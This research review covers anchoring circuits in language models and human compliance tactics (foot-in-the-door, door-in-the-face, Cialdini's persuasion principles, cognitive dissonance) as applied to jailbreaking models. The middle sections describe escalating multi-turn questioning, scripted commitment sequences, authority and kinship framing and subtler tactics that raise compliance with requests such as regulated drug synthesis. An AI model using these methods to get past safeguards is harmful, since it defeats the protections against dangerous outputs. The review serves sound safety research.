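*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used 100 questions from a public collection of anchoring experiments. Each question had nine possible answers: the correct value, a low anchor, a high anchor and values across the range. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that contained one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced the anchor with a row of Xs that had the same number of tokens, so a difference in length could not explain the results.

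Owusu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The models answered with a letter, and the team averaged the results over 20 random orders of the options because models can favour particular letters or positions.

Their first measure was the change in the expected answer from the control prompt to the anchored one, divided by the range of the options. In the example, the range is 34 days, so a shift of 0.134 would add about 4.6 days to the expected answer.

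The second measure compares two of the options:

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

Under the softmax, e^m is the number of times more probable the correct option is than the anchor. If the irrelevant number lowers m by 2.29, it divides that ratio by e^2.29, or about 10. All four models shifted in the expected direction on average:

| Model | Shift in expected answer (low / high anchor) | Change in m (low / high anchor) | Questions that shifted as expected, out of 100 (low / high anchor) |
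|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | −0.112 / +0.134 | −1.28 / −2.29 | 98 / 95 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | −0.141 / +0.202 | −3.69 / −7.10 | 75 / 82 |
| Llama, base | −0.035 / +0.042 | −0.12 / −0.31 | 98 / 87 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | −0.063 / +0.023 | −0.78 / −1.41 | 92 / 65 |

The two measures sometimes give different results. With a high anchor, instruction tuning roughly halved the shift in Llama's expected answer but more than quadrupled the change in m. One possible reason is that tuning spreads a model's logits further apart, so the same influence produces a bigger difference between them. Across questions, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.75 in base Llama to 0.18 in tuned Llama, both with high anchors. Owusu and colleagues used m to look for pathways, so their findings in tuned Llama may be weak evidence about how far its estimates move.

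To find the pathways, the researchers treated the model as a network of components joined by connections called edges. The components include attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. They scored each edge by multiplying how much its signal differed between the anchored and control prompts by how strongly m responded to a small change in that signal. Measuring this response at a single point can be misleading, so the best version of the method averaged it over a series of steps from one prompt to the other.

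These scores are estimates, and Owusu and colleagues tested them by intervening. They ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked edges as they were, and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored prompt. They then calculated how much of the gap in m the kept edges preserved:

faithfulness = (m with kept edges − m anchored) / (m control − m anchored)

If m is 5 for the control prompt, 3 for the anchored prompt and 4.8 with the kept edges, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers repeated this while keeping between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and summarised the results by the area under the curve. The best method scored between 0.915 and 0.971 in all eight combinations of model and anchor, while rankings of whole components scored only 0.36 to 0.71. This suggests that the number exerts its influence through particular connections rather than through a small set of "biased" components.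 *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports similar evidence from two models that read images. Disabling attention heads one at a time, 576 in one model and 784 in the other, never eliminated anchoring.

The score is an area that covers large sets of edges as well as small ones, so a score above 0.91 does not mean that a tiny circuit preserves 91% of the gap. Random sets of edges scored about 0.25 to 0.33. For comparison, a curve that stays at zero until half the edges are in place and then climbs in a straight line to one has an area of 0.25. The results for the top 5% of edges are more informative about small circuits. These edges preserved at least two thirds of the gap in seven of the eight cases, but only 41% for tuned Llama with low anchors.

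Low and high anchors acted in almost the same layers. In each model, the layer importance profiles for the two anchors correlated above 0.99, and about two thirds of the top 5% of edges were the same. Edges chosen with one anchor also worked well for the other.

Instruction tuning changed which edges mattered most but not their general location. In base Qwen with low anchors, the model's own top 5% of edges preserved 92% of the gap, while the top 5% from the tuned version preserved only 29%. With high anchors, the edges transferred much better. A developer who found a way to suppress anchoring in a base model would have to check that it still worked after tuning.

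### What the pathways do and do not explain

These experiments give causal evidence about which connections carry the difference between a prompt with a number and a prompt with Xs. That difference includes everything a model does when it reads a number, some of which may be unrelated to bias. This general processing of numbers could also explain why low and high anchors have nearly the same profile, because both contrasts replace a row of Xs with a number in the same sentence. Comparing low anchors directly with high ones would cancel out whatever they share.

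The anchor was also one of the nine options. A model that favours an option because its value has just appeared in the text would shift towards the anchor on both measures without changing its estimate of the quantity. Researchers could test for this by removing the anchor from the options and checking whether the probability still moves to values near it.

Anchoring also depends on the number of options. Tuned Qwen shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on 2% with two. With two options, a high anchor lowered its answers on average. Neither simple copying nor any of the three accounts of human anchoring can explain that reversal.

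The pathways also don't favour one of those accounts over the others, so each would need its own test. If the model retrieves facts that fit the anchor, those facts should become easier to read from its activations before it answers. If the number distorts the scale, an anchor in metres should have much less effect on an answer in miles.

### Confidence and depth

In an earlier 2026 paper, Owusu and Feldman found that anchoring depends on how confident a model is. A model can resist an anchor when it is confidently wrong, and it remains susceptible when its confidence is low, even if it is accurate. People are also thought to rely more on anchors when they are uncertain, so the same factor appears to moderate anchoring in people and models.

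The softmax alone could make anchoring weaker when a model is confident. Suppose a model is choosing between two options, and an irrelevant number lowers the favourite's lead by 2 logits. If the lead was 1, the favourite's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If the lead was 5, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. Anything that shifts the logits, including a flattering remark or a spelling mistake, will change a confident model's probabilities less. A dependence on confidence is therefore weak evidence that models and people share a process. The evidence would be stronger if the number also shifted the logits themselves less when the model was confident.

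Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it acts in a model's early layers. They added noise to the tokens in a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restored the original activation at one token and one layer, and measured how far the output returned to normal. Restoring activations at the anchor's tokens helped only before the middle layers. The test used ten questions, all of which had already shown anchoring. Owusu and colleagues also found Llama's important edges early in the network, but they found Qwen's in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not shallow in all models.

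The result for Llama has another possible interpretation. Attention copies information from the anchor's position to the position where the model writes its answer. After that, restoring the anchor's position has little effect, even if later layers still use the copied information. The experiment may therefore show when this information is copied without showing where it affects the estimate.

### From numbers to refusals

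Researchers have gradually broadened their use of the word "anchoring". *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) studied how numbers printed on images shift the quality scores that models give the images. This use is close to the original meaning, because the anchor is a number and the outcome is a position on a scale. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), the anchor is an earlier verdict on whether code is secure. Most models' judgments moved towards the verdict, but a GPT model's moved away from it, and the direction of Mistral's shift depended on how firmly the verdict was stated. The verdict is also evidence about the code, since a reviewer who called it safe may have had a reason.

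*Anchoring the Mind of Multimodal Reasoners* (2026) uses "anchoring" for a jailbreak effect in which safety judgements are "disproportionately influenced by the first piece of information received". This definition does not require an estimate, number or scale. It would also cover the effect that Miao and colleagues call priming, and nearly any other way the start of a conversation affects its end. Anchoring in humans has replicated well, but those replications are not evidence for an effect defined this broadly.

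The extension could still be right if a model forms something like an estimate of how harmful a request is and refuses when that estimate is high. Researchers could first test this with actual numbers by putting an irrelevant number before a request, asking the model to rate the request's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and separately recording whether it refuses when not asked for a rating. If the number changes both the ratings and the refusals, anchoring affects the decision to refuse. If it changes only the ratings, it affects how the model uses the scale, as in Frederick and Mochon's account, and the safety failure needs another explanation.

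If earlier text acts as an anchor in the way a number does, it should pull the model's harm ratings towards the text's own rating from both sides. Suppose that the text would rate 50 for harm and that the anchoring index is 0.36, as it was for the wheel. The model would then rate one request about 69 instead of 80 and another about 31 instead of 20. The text should therefore make the model more likely to answer the more dangerous request and less likely to answer the milder one. If compliance with both rises, the text has loosened the model's rules in general rather than anchored its ratings. A test would need requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so that compliance can rise or fall.

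The definition also says that the first piece of information has a special influence. Researchers could test this by presenting the same pieces in different orders before the same final request. If the most recent piece matters as much as the first, the effect is an ordinary influence of context.

The pathways that Owusu and colleagues found allow a more direct test. Researchers could identify the edges that carry irrelevant numbers in a model, then set them to their control values while the model reads the earlier text and the request. If the two effects share a mechanism, the earlier text should lose much of its influence on whether the model refuses and on the internal direction that carries refusal. Resetting an equal number of other important edges should reduce that influence less. If these predictions failed, the two effects might still resemble each other more loosely, but the circuit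 studies would not support calling the jailbreak "anchoring".

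## Consistency pressure and sequences of requests

Often, the earlier text that changes a model's answer is another request and the model's reply to it. Psychologists have studied such sequences in people since the 1960s and found two effects. People are more likely to grant a large request after granting a small one, and more likely to grant a small request after refusing a large one. A drive to be consistent could explain the first effect, but it predicts the opposite of the second, so studying both helps test the claim that consistency makes language models comply.

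### Foot-in-the-door in people

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in California and asked them a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in each woman's house listing all the products in it. Of the women who had answered the questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who had received no earlier call.

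In a second experiment, the researchers asked people to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawn. About 17% agreed with no earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. Among people who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, 47% agreed, although the topic, the task and the person asking had all changed. The shared topic mattered, but it could not account for the whole effect.

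Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. This fits self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own conduct. Macmillan's *14.3 Effects of Others’ Requests*, a textbook chapter, suggests that the first request can also create trust in the person asking, or commitment to a cause or product. It adds that the technique works especially well for charities and political causes.

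The effect is typically much smaller than in the famous soap experiment, where the correlation between an earlier small request and later compliance was about 0.32. Reviews in the 1980s found an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

### Door-in-the-face in people

Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. When this was the first request, 16.7% agreed, but 50.0% did after refusing to work with young offenders every week for two years. When the experimenter merely described the larger commitment before asking for the smaller one, 25% agreed. In another experiment, the gain disappeared when a different person made the second request. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the students agreed because they felt they should return the requester's concession.

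In 2021 Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and found compliance rates similar to those in the original study. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, explains that the researchers chose this experiment as a first step in asking whether classic results still apply.

However, the effect is small across many experiments. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites meta-analyses with average correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15, and one that found an odds ratio of 1.46. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of people would agree when asked directly, multiplying the odds of agreement by 1.46 raises that share to about 38%.

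The effect is stronger for causes that help others, and it requires the second request to follow the first without delay, in the same interaction. If a different person makes the second request, the effect reverses unless the first requester stays present. An excessive first request can also make people less willing to agree to the second than if the first had never been made. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Besides returned concessions, they have proposed guilt, a sense of social responsibility, and contrast, in which the second request looks smaller beside the first.

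In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham (1975) separated the effect of consistency from the effect of returning a concession. They telephoned people and asked them to answer either eight survey questions, which almost anyone would accept, or fifty, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organisation later asked the same people to answer thirty. It had not conceded anything, so they had no concession to return. As self-perception theory predicts, those who had accepted the short survey agreed more often than people with no earlier call, and those who had refused the long one agreed less often.

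A refusal may therefore make people more likely to refuse again, while a concession by the person asking may make agreement more likely. The net effect depends on which is stronger.

### The claim that jailbreaks restore consistency

Wang and colleagues use cognitive dissonance to explain jailbreaks of language models. They argue that an attack can remove the conflict between a model's helpfulness and its safety rules by changing how the model sees itself, changing how it sees the question, or applying outside pressure. In their own method, they ask increasingly sensitive questions, on the theory that a model that has answered the earlier ones will keep answering to stay consistent.

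The theory fits so many jailbreaks because it doesn't specify what a model should be consistent with. A refusal is consistent with the safety rules, while an answer is consistent with an assigned role or an earlier reply. To explain a particular jailbreak, the theory would have to predict in advance which of these the model would stay consistent with.

On 60 harmful questions, the method succeeded 83.9% of the time on average across eight then-current models. Direct questions succeeded between 0% and 15% of the time, depending on the model. On two Claude models, two earlier automated attacks never succeeded, while the new method succeeded on 68.3% and 83.3% of questions. GPT-4, which judged the results, probably overcounted successes somewhat. On 96 hand-labelled dialogues, it recognised 99% of the successes but was right only 91% of the time, so nearly all its errors were failures counted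 as successes.

Even so, an error of that size could not produce the gap between 5% and 84%, so the method clearly got past many refusals. But it also used more turns than a direct question, framed the request differently, put related material into the context and continued after a refusal. Any of these could have raised the success rate even in a system with no tendency towards consistency.

The method worked less well for hate speech and harassment, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such requests are hard to split into smaller questions. If so, the method may work because it divides a task into parts that each look harmless, rather than because of consistency pressure, which should apply to any request that follows a smaller one of the same kind.

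### Seven principles of persuasion

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026) reports a much more controlled experiment. It tests seven principles of persuasion that Robert Cialdini, a co-author, has described in people. One is commitment, which the researchers created with a foot-in-the-door sequence. Others include social proof, the tendency to follow what others do, and unity, a sense of shared identity.

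The researchers asked three models for help in making regulated substances. They chose six substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, and wrote a pair of prompts for each principle, one using the principle and one leaving it out. With 500 conversations for each combination, this gave

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

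Overall, the compliance rate rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The averages for each principle were:

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
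| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the total increase. Without it, the average gain would be about 12 points instead of 16.

Wording affected compliance even before the researchers added any principle. In the control column, compliance rates ranged from 19% to 57%, although the researchers requested the same substances from the same models. This 38-point spread is larger than the effect of any principle. The controls differed from one another because each was meant to match the length, tone and setting of its own persuasive version. Some gave the model a role to play, and one included a statement that university courses commonly discuss the topic.

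A matched control removes the effect of the shared wording, but the remaining difference still comes from one particular change of words. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that changing the person asking from a stranger to a close relative raised one model's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance. The researchers interpret this as unity. But the character in the story would also know a relative's purposes, which could make the request seem less suspicious. With only one pair of wordings per principle, even 126,000 conversations cannot separate these explanations. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles.

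Commitment had the weakest control. In the persuasive version, the model first appeared to answer an easier request of the same kind and then received the target request, while the control contained only the target request. The persuasive version therefore had more turns, more related information and a worked example of the kind of answer the user wanted, as well as the model's earlier agreement. The 36-point increase combines the effects of all these differences.

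According to Jordan, the researchers also scripted the model's reply to the easier request. In people, consistency pressure depends on having chosen freely, but the model did not choose this reply. A model has access only to the text, so a scripted reply may affect it as much as one it generated. If so, the effect depends on what the transcript contains, and the act of deciding plays no part in causing it.

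The size of the commitment effect differed between models. Jordan reports that compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8% for GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose by only 15.9 points, which put commitment fifth among the seven principles. Jordan takes this as evidence that the ranking depends on the model. However, the averages of 47% and 83% imply that Haiku already complied with about 82% of the plain requests, so it could not have gained more than about 18 points, and this ceiling could explain commitment's low ranking.

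The interpretation also depends on how compliance was measured. GPT-5 mini graded the replies, including its own, as no, partial or full compliance, and the reported rates include partial compliance. Its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. This is good agreement overall, but it does not show whether the grading was equally accurate with and without each principle.

### From the pilot to the main study

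The earlier pilot shows even more clearly how much the control wording matters. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model. They asked it to insult the user in half of the conversations and to help make a regulated drug in the other half. The seven principles raised the average compliance rate from 33.3% to 72.0%. Commitment raised compliance from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug.

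The drug request had a compliance rate of 0.7% when the user asked it plainly, but 99.9% in the control for liking, which was not meant to persuade. Praise could not raise compliance any further, and the rate with it was 99.6%. Comparing the liking control with the plain request suggests that an ordinary change of wording had a larger effect than nearly all the principles.

Some controls also contained a cue that could reduce compliance. For authority, the persuasive version cited a famous AI developer, while the control cited someone who knew nothing about AI. The insult rates were 72.4% and 31.9%, respectively. The name mattered, but this comparison cannot show how much the expert raised compliance and how much the other person lowered it. The plain request had a rate of 18.8%, so if anything, citing the person who knew nothing about AI also seems to have raised compliance.

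The main study found a smaller average increase, 16 points rather than 39. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to more resistant models and harder requests. The models, requests, prompts and scoring all changed between the studies, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. In a small follow-up with the larger GPT-4o, the principles worked in only half of the cases, because in the others the model nearly always complied or nearly always refused.

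The researchers also changed how they applied some principles. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, quotes two of them as saying that compliance rates "plummet" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, and that they had to make the tactics subtler. This is a sensible way to look for an effect, but it means that the final prompts partly reflect which versions worked. The main study was preregistered, which restricts choices made after the data are collected but not the earlier search for effective wordings.

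### What "parahuman" means

Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it closely resembles human motivation and behaviour. They say that a model may behave "as if" it felt embarrassment or wanted to fit in, although it lacks human biology and experience. The term describes this resemblance without explaining what produces it.

The researchers suggest that persuasion works on models because of their training data. In human writing, people often defer to experts, return favours and follow through on commitments. A model that learns to predict such text should give a higher probability to agreement after an expert's name or a favour. Training on human feedback could strengthen this tendency, because the people who rate replies tend to reward polite and cooperative ones. The researchers present this as the most plausible account but say they do not know exactly why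 persuasion works.

This explanation treats the models' behaviour as context-following and does not assume that agreeing relieves an internal pressure. The researchers call the weakness "sociological, not technical", but by their own account its immediate cause is what the network learned from text and ratings, which developers can change.

Dolan reports a result that helps distinguish learned associations from a motive to fit in. The two researchers said that models were more likely to do something when told that a survey of people recommended it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. A model with a motive to conform to others like itself should give at least some weight to other AIs. A model that had learned from human writing would have been trained on far more examples of people following people. The evidence is not entirely consistent, though, because in the pilot a claim that most other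 language models had agreed raised compliance with the insult request from 90.4% to 95.8%.

Jordan's study of the door-in-the-face technique found that models trained on similar text do not all respond in the same direction. If human text alone produced the effects, the models' responses should at least agree in direction.

### Nine models and a refused request

In August 2026, Jordan tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main experiment used 60 requests for a negative opinion about an institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger version of each request asked the model to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and say that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. The smaller version made none of these three demands.

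Each conversation ended with the same smaller request, and Jordan varied what came before it:

- nothing
- a harmless factual question on the same topic, which the model answered
- a larger request on an unrelated topic, which the model was expected to refuse
- the larger version of the same request, which the model was also expected to refuse

Unlike in the commitment experiment, the model wrote the earlier replies itself. Two models from other companies judged each final reply, and it counted as compliance only if both said so. Each condition had ten conversations per request, or 600 per model. The effect of an earlier turn is the average, over the 60 requests, of

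compliance rate after the earlier turn − compliance rate when asked directly

The table gives these effects in percentage points. The last two columns, on unrelated refusals, come from a second comparison that used its own direct requests and related refusals, so subtracting one column from another gives only approximate results.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger version | After an unrelated large request | Related minus unrelated |
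|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +36.5 | +16.8 | +21.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +25.8 | +10.7 | +16.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.7 | +16.7 | −6.5 | +22.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +13.7 | +0.3 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | +5.2 | −12.8 | +16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −2.2 | −11.8 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −15.5 | −23.8 | +5.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −16.0 | −30.5 | +12.3 |
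| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −23.0 | −25.8 | +0.7 |

The larger version raised compliance on four Anthropic models and lowered it on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but the effects on them differed by 59.5 points, so starting rates do not explain the reversal. Model size does not explain it either.

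Compliance rose by 36.5 percentage points in Opus 5, slightly more than the 33.3 points Cialdini and colleagues found in students. The odds of compliance rose about 4.6-fold in Opus 5 and fivefold in the students, both far more than the 1.46-fold average in the human studies.

Asking a harmless question on the same topic first lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The measured effect of door-in-the-face therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Haiku 4.5, for example, complied 0.3% of the time after the harmless question, 13.8% after the larger request and 29.8% when asked directly. The technique appears to raise compliance by 13.5 points compared with the harmless question, but to lower it by 16.0 compared with the direct request. Jordan uses the direct request as the baseline, which answers the practical question of whether the technique works better than simply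 asking.

The comparison between related and unrelated requests gave more uniform results. Every model complied more often after a larger version of the same request than after an unrelated request, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven of them. Jordan calls this difference a premium for the concession. In this respect the models resemble the students, who responded only when the same person made the concession.

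### Did the models refuse the larger request?

The door-in-the-face technique requires the model to refuse a larger request first, and Opus 5 often did not clearly refuse. Both judges labelled its reply a refusal in only 57.5% of the conversations. Many of the other replies contained a partial answer. Of 15 replies that Jordan read, four gave the full ranking and seven were complete refusals.

Opus 5 granted the smaller request 42.3% of the time after clearly refusing the larger one, and 97.0% to 98.3% of the time after other replies. These figures imply that more than 60% of its compliant answers followed a larger request that it had not clearly refused. A model that has already ranked the agencies can pick the worst one from its own list. Complying in that case is closer to foot-in-the-door, or to copying, than to door-in-the-face.

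The remaining effect is substantial. The requests whose larger version Opus 5 clearly refused were also ones it seldom granted when asked directly. When Jordan compared the conditions within the same requests, keeping only clear refusals, he found an increase of 33.7 points, or 27.0 if every conversation counts equally. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because it selects conversations by what the model did after the experiment began.

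Partial answers could also contribute to the concession premium. Part of a ranking helps with a smaller request on the same topic but not with one on another topic. Jordan found that keeping only conversations in which the model declined the larger request changed the premium by at most 3.7 points. But the study usually counts partial answers as declining, so this check may not exclude all of them.

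### Refusals from public benchmarks

The gain did not extend to ordinary refusals. Jordan gave six of the models requests from ten public benchmarks (standard collections of test requests) and selected those that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The selection left out clearly harmful requests. Across these 399 pairs of model and request, first asking for a larger version of the request, which the model refused, did not reliably raise any model's compliance. Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7.

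Jordan attributes the difference mainly to the type of content requested. Most of the benchmark requests are for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, while the 60 requests in the main experiment are only for an opinion. To test this, Jordan had 265 requests for usable content rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions every time. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would have answered about 29 every time by chance.

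This shows that the content of a request can matter far more than the conversation before it. It does not show that the kind of content causes door-in-the-face to work or fail, because the rewritten requests no longer drew refusals for the technique to overcome. In a separate comparison across six models, the effect was +20.5 points for requests that asked only for an explanation or opinion and −11.7 points for those that asked for something usable. But Jordan did not assign requests to these groups at random, and each condition had only one reply per request.

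The study is also limited as evidence about jailbreaks. Its main experiment used 60 requests, all following one pattern, for opinions that models were reluctant to give. Jordan chose these requests because Opus 5 sometimes refused them. The gains on Anthropic's models are good evidence that an earlier refusal can change a later answer, but they are not evidence that the technique overcomes refusals of dangerous requests.

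### Does consistency explain the results?

In its simplest form, the consistency account predicts that a model which has granted a request will tend to grant the next, and that one which has refused will tend to refuse. The commitment result fits the first prediction. Jordan's harmless question seems to contradict it, since the models answered a question on the topic and then became less likely to give the opinion. GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash took part in both studies:

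| Model | After an easier request of the same kind (Meincke and colleagues) | After a harmless question on the topic (Jordan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +33.1 | −34.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | +15.9 | −29.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +59.9 | −10.5 |

The studies used different target requests and scoring, so only the directions of their effects are comparable. The effects may have gone in opposite directions because the earlier replies differed. In the commitment experiment, the earlier reply was the same kind of answer that the user would ask for next. In Jordan's experiment, it was a neutral factual answer, and the next request was for a one-sided opinion. A model that continued in the same manner would comply in the first case and decline in the second.

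The second prediction fits some models but not others. An unrelated refusal lowered compliance on five models, made no clear difference on two and raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. Pressure to repeat a refusal cannot explain the increases. The concession premium is also hard to reconcile with a simple consistency account. When the topic is the same, the smaller request resembles the refused one much more closely, so consistency should favour another refusal.

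Jordan proposes a more precise version, in which a model stays within the scope of its earlier answer. If it declined to rank every agency because it lacked evidence for an objective ranking, it can still offer a tentative opinion without contradicting itself. But a refusal to write harmful instructions also covers a request for shorter ones. This would explain why the technique worked for opinions and failed for usable content.

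This version is testable, but the study has not yet tested it. Jordan had registered a prediction that Opus 5 would change its answer when it objected to a lack of evidence, but not when it considered the request wrong. None of the 60 requests clearly drew the second kind of objection, so Jordan could not compare the two. Refusals that ended by offering something like the smaller request predicted later compliance, with an odds ratio of 5.3, but the association disappeared once Jordan accounted for the content of the request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

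Jordan suggests inserting the same refusal with and without such an offer, then measuring how the model answers the same smaller request. This would be a much better test because only the scope of the refusal would change. If the scope account is right, the offer will raise compliance even when the model did not write it.

Another possible reason for the falls is that the models recognised the tactic. Door-in-the-face can backfire when people recognise it. None of the 5,400 final replies in the main door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion tactic, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Meincke and colleagues saw models comment on flattery in their written reasoning, and a model may leave such a comment out of its reply.

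### Three explanations and the controls that separate them

Several processes could make an earlier reply affect a later one. In *self-consistency*, the earlier reply matters because the model treats it as its own. In *topic carry-over*, the earlier text supplies information or makes the subject seem legitimate. In *policy continuation*, the model infers from the conversation how an assistant handles requests of this kind and continues in the same way. Only self-consistency resembles the theory of commitment in humans.

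The most direct test of self-consistency is to keep the earlier reply word for word and say that someone else wrote it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for compliance with a borderline request, compared with compliance after a harmless exchange of the same length on another topic.

| Earlier text | Self-consistency | Topic carry-over | Policy continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply granting a related request | Rises | Rises | Rises |
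| The same reply, attributed to another assistant | Little change | Rises | Rises |
| The same background information, with no request granted | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| The model's own reply granting a similar kind of request on another topic | Rises | Little change | Rises |

The commitment experiment used only the first kind of text, for which all three explanations predict a rise. Wang and colleagues also used only this kind, in a less controlled way.

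Moving the earlier reply into a quotation in the user's message changes its attribution, but also its position and format, and models may give different weight to text in the user's turns and in their own. A cleaner test would leave the reply where it was and add a note saying that another system wrote it, with a control condition in which the note says that the model wrote it. Researchers could also compare replies that the model generated with scripted ones that make the same points. If both have the same effect, the effect does not depend on the model having produced the reply.

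The same design works for refusals. Jordan's unrelated refusal is already a partial test of policy continuation, because it keeps the refusal and changes the topic. But the study had no harmless exchange on an unrelated topic, which Jordan identifies as the missing condition, so it can't isolate the effect of changing the topic. With that condition, a fall in compliance after an unrelated refusal could count as evidence that models continue refusing, instead of possibly reflecting the abrupt change of topic.

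The concession premium needs a different control, since returning a concession depends on who is asking. Researchers could keep Jordan's related requests and replies unchanged and add a statement, before the smaller request, that a new user has taken over the conversation. In people, the effect disappears or reverses when the smaller request comes from someone new, who has not conceded anything. If the premium also disappears in models, something in them follows the human pattern closely enough to justify the comparison, although they could have learned that pattern from text. If it remains, the models are responding to the relation between the two requests, and the effect should not be called reciprocity.

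## Cognitive dissonance

Wang and colleagues explain jailbreaks by cognitive dissonance, which involves a discomfort that people want to relieve as well as a preference for consistency. In 2025, psychologists ran the theory's standard experiment on the language model GPT-4o, and its answers shifted in the way textbooks describe for people. A year earlier, 39 laboratories had reported running the experiment on people without finding that pattern.

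### The standard experiment and its rival explanations

Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* recounts his example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous. Quitting would remove the conflict, but the smoker is more likely to find fault with the evidence, or to think of a grandmother who has smoked all her life and is 90.

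Psychologists test the theory by getting people to argue for a position they oppose and then asking for their opinion, a procedure called induced compliance. In early versions, a small payment changed opinions more than a large one, supposedly because a large one was reason enough to write the arguments. Later versions vary choice by reminding some participants that they are free to decline and simply telling the others to write. Participants who agreed freely can't blame the instruction, so they should feel more dissonance than the others and move further towards the position they defended.

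Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people infer their attitudes from their own conduct, which would explain the change in attitude without discomfort. People can infer more from an essay they chose to write than from one written to order, so Bem's self-perception theory also predicts an effect of choice. Finding that effect therefore cannot decide between his theory and Festinger's. A third possibility is self-persuasion, in which people are convinced by arguments they think up themselves, with no need for discomfort or choice.

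Researchers also use "cognitive dissonance" to describe several other phenomena in language models. Liu, Casper and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, study cases where a model's answers disagree with what its internal activations indicate is true. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, study gaps between a model's stated answers and its "revealed beliefs". *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) gives models contradictory prompts and looks for hedging or sudden changes of position. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, presents models with evidence that conflicts with their views on health claims. None of these is the conflict between an attitude and a freely chosen act that the classic experiments were meant to create.

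### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. For the Putin essays, the researchers told the model that it could choose which side to take, but that they already had several essays on one side and needed more on the other.

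The model then rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision from 1 to 7. The researchers called this an unrelated task and told the model to give its "true perceptions" instead of relying on the essay. They combined the four ratings into one score, measured in standard deviations. The score averaged 1.04 after a favourable essay, −1.03 after a hostile one and 0.00 after the essay on statistics.

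The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half of the prompts offered a choice, as before. The others told the model that it "must" write a particular essay and added "I insist". The average scores were:

| Essay | Model ordered to write it | Model offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

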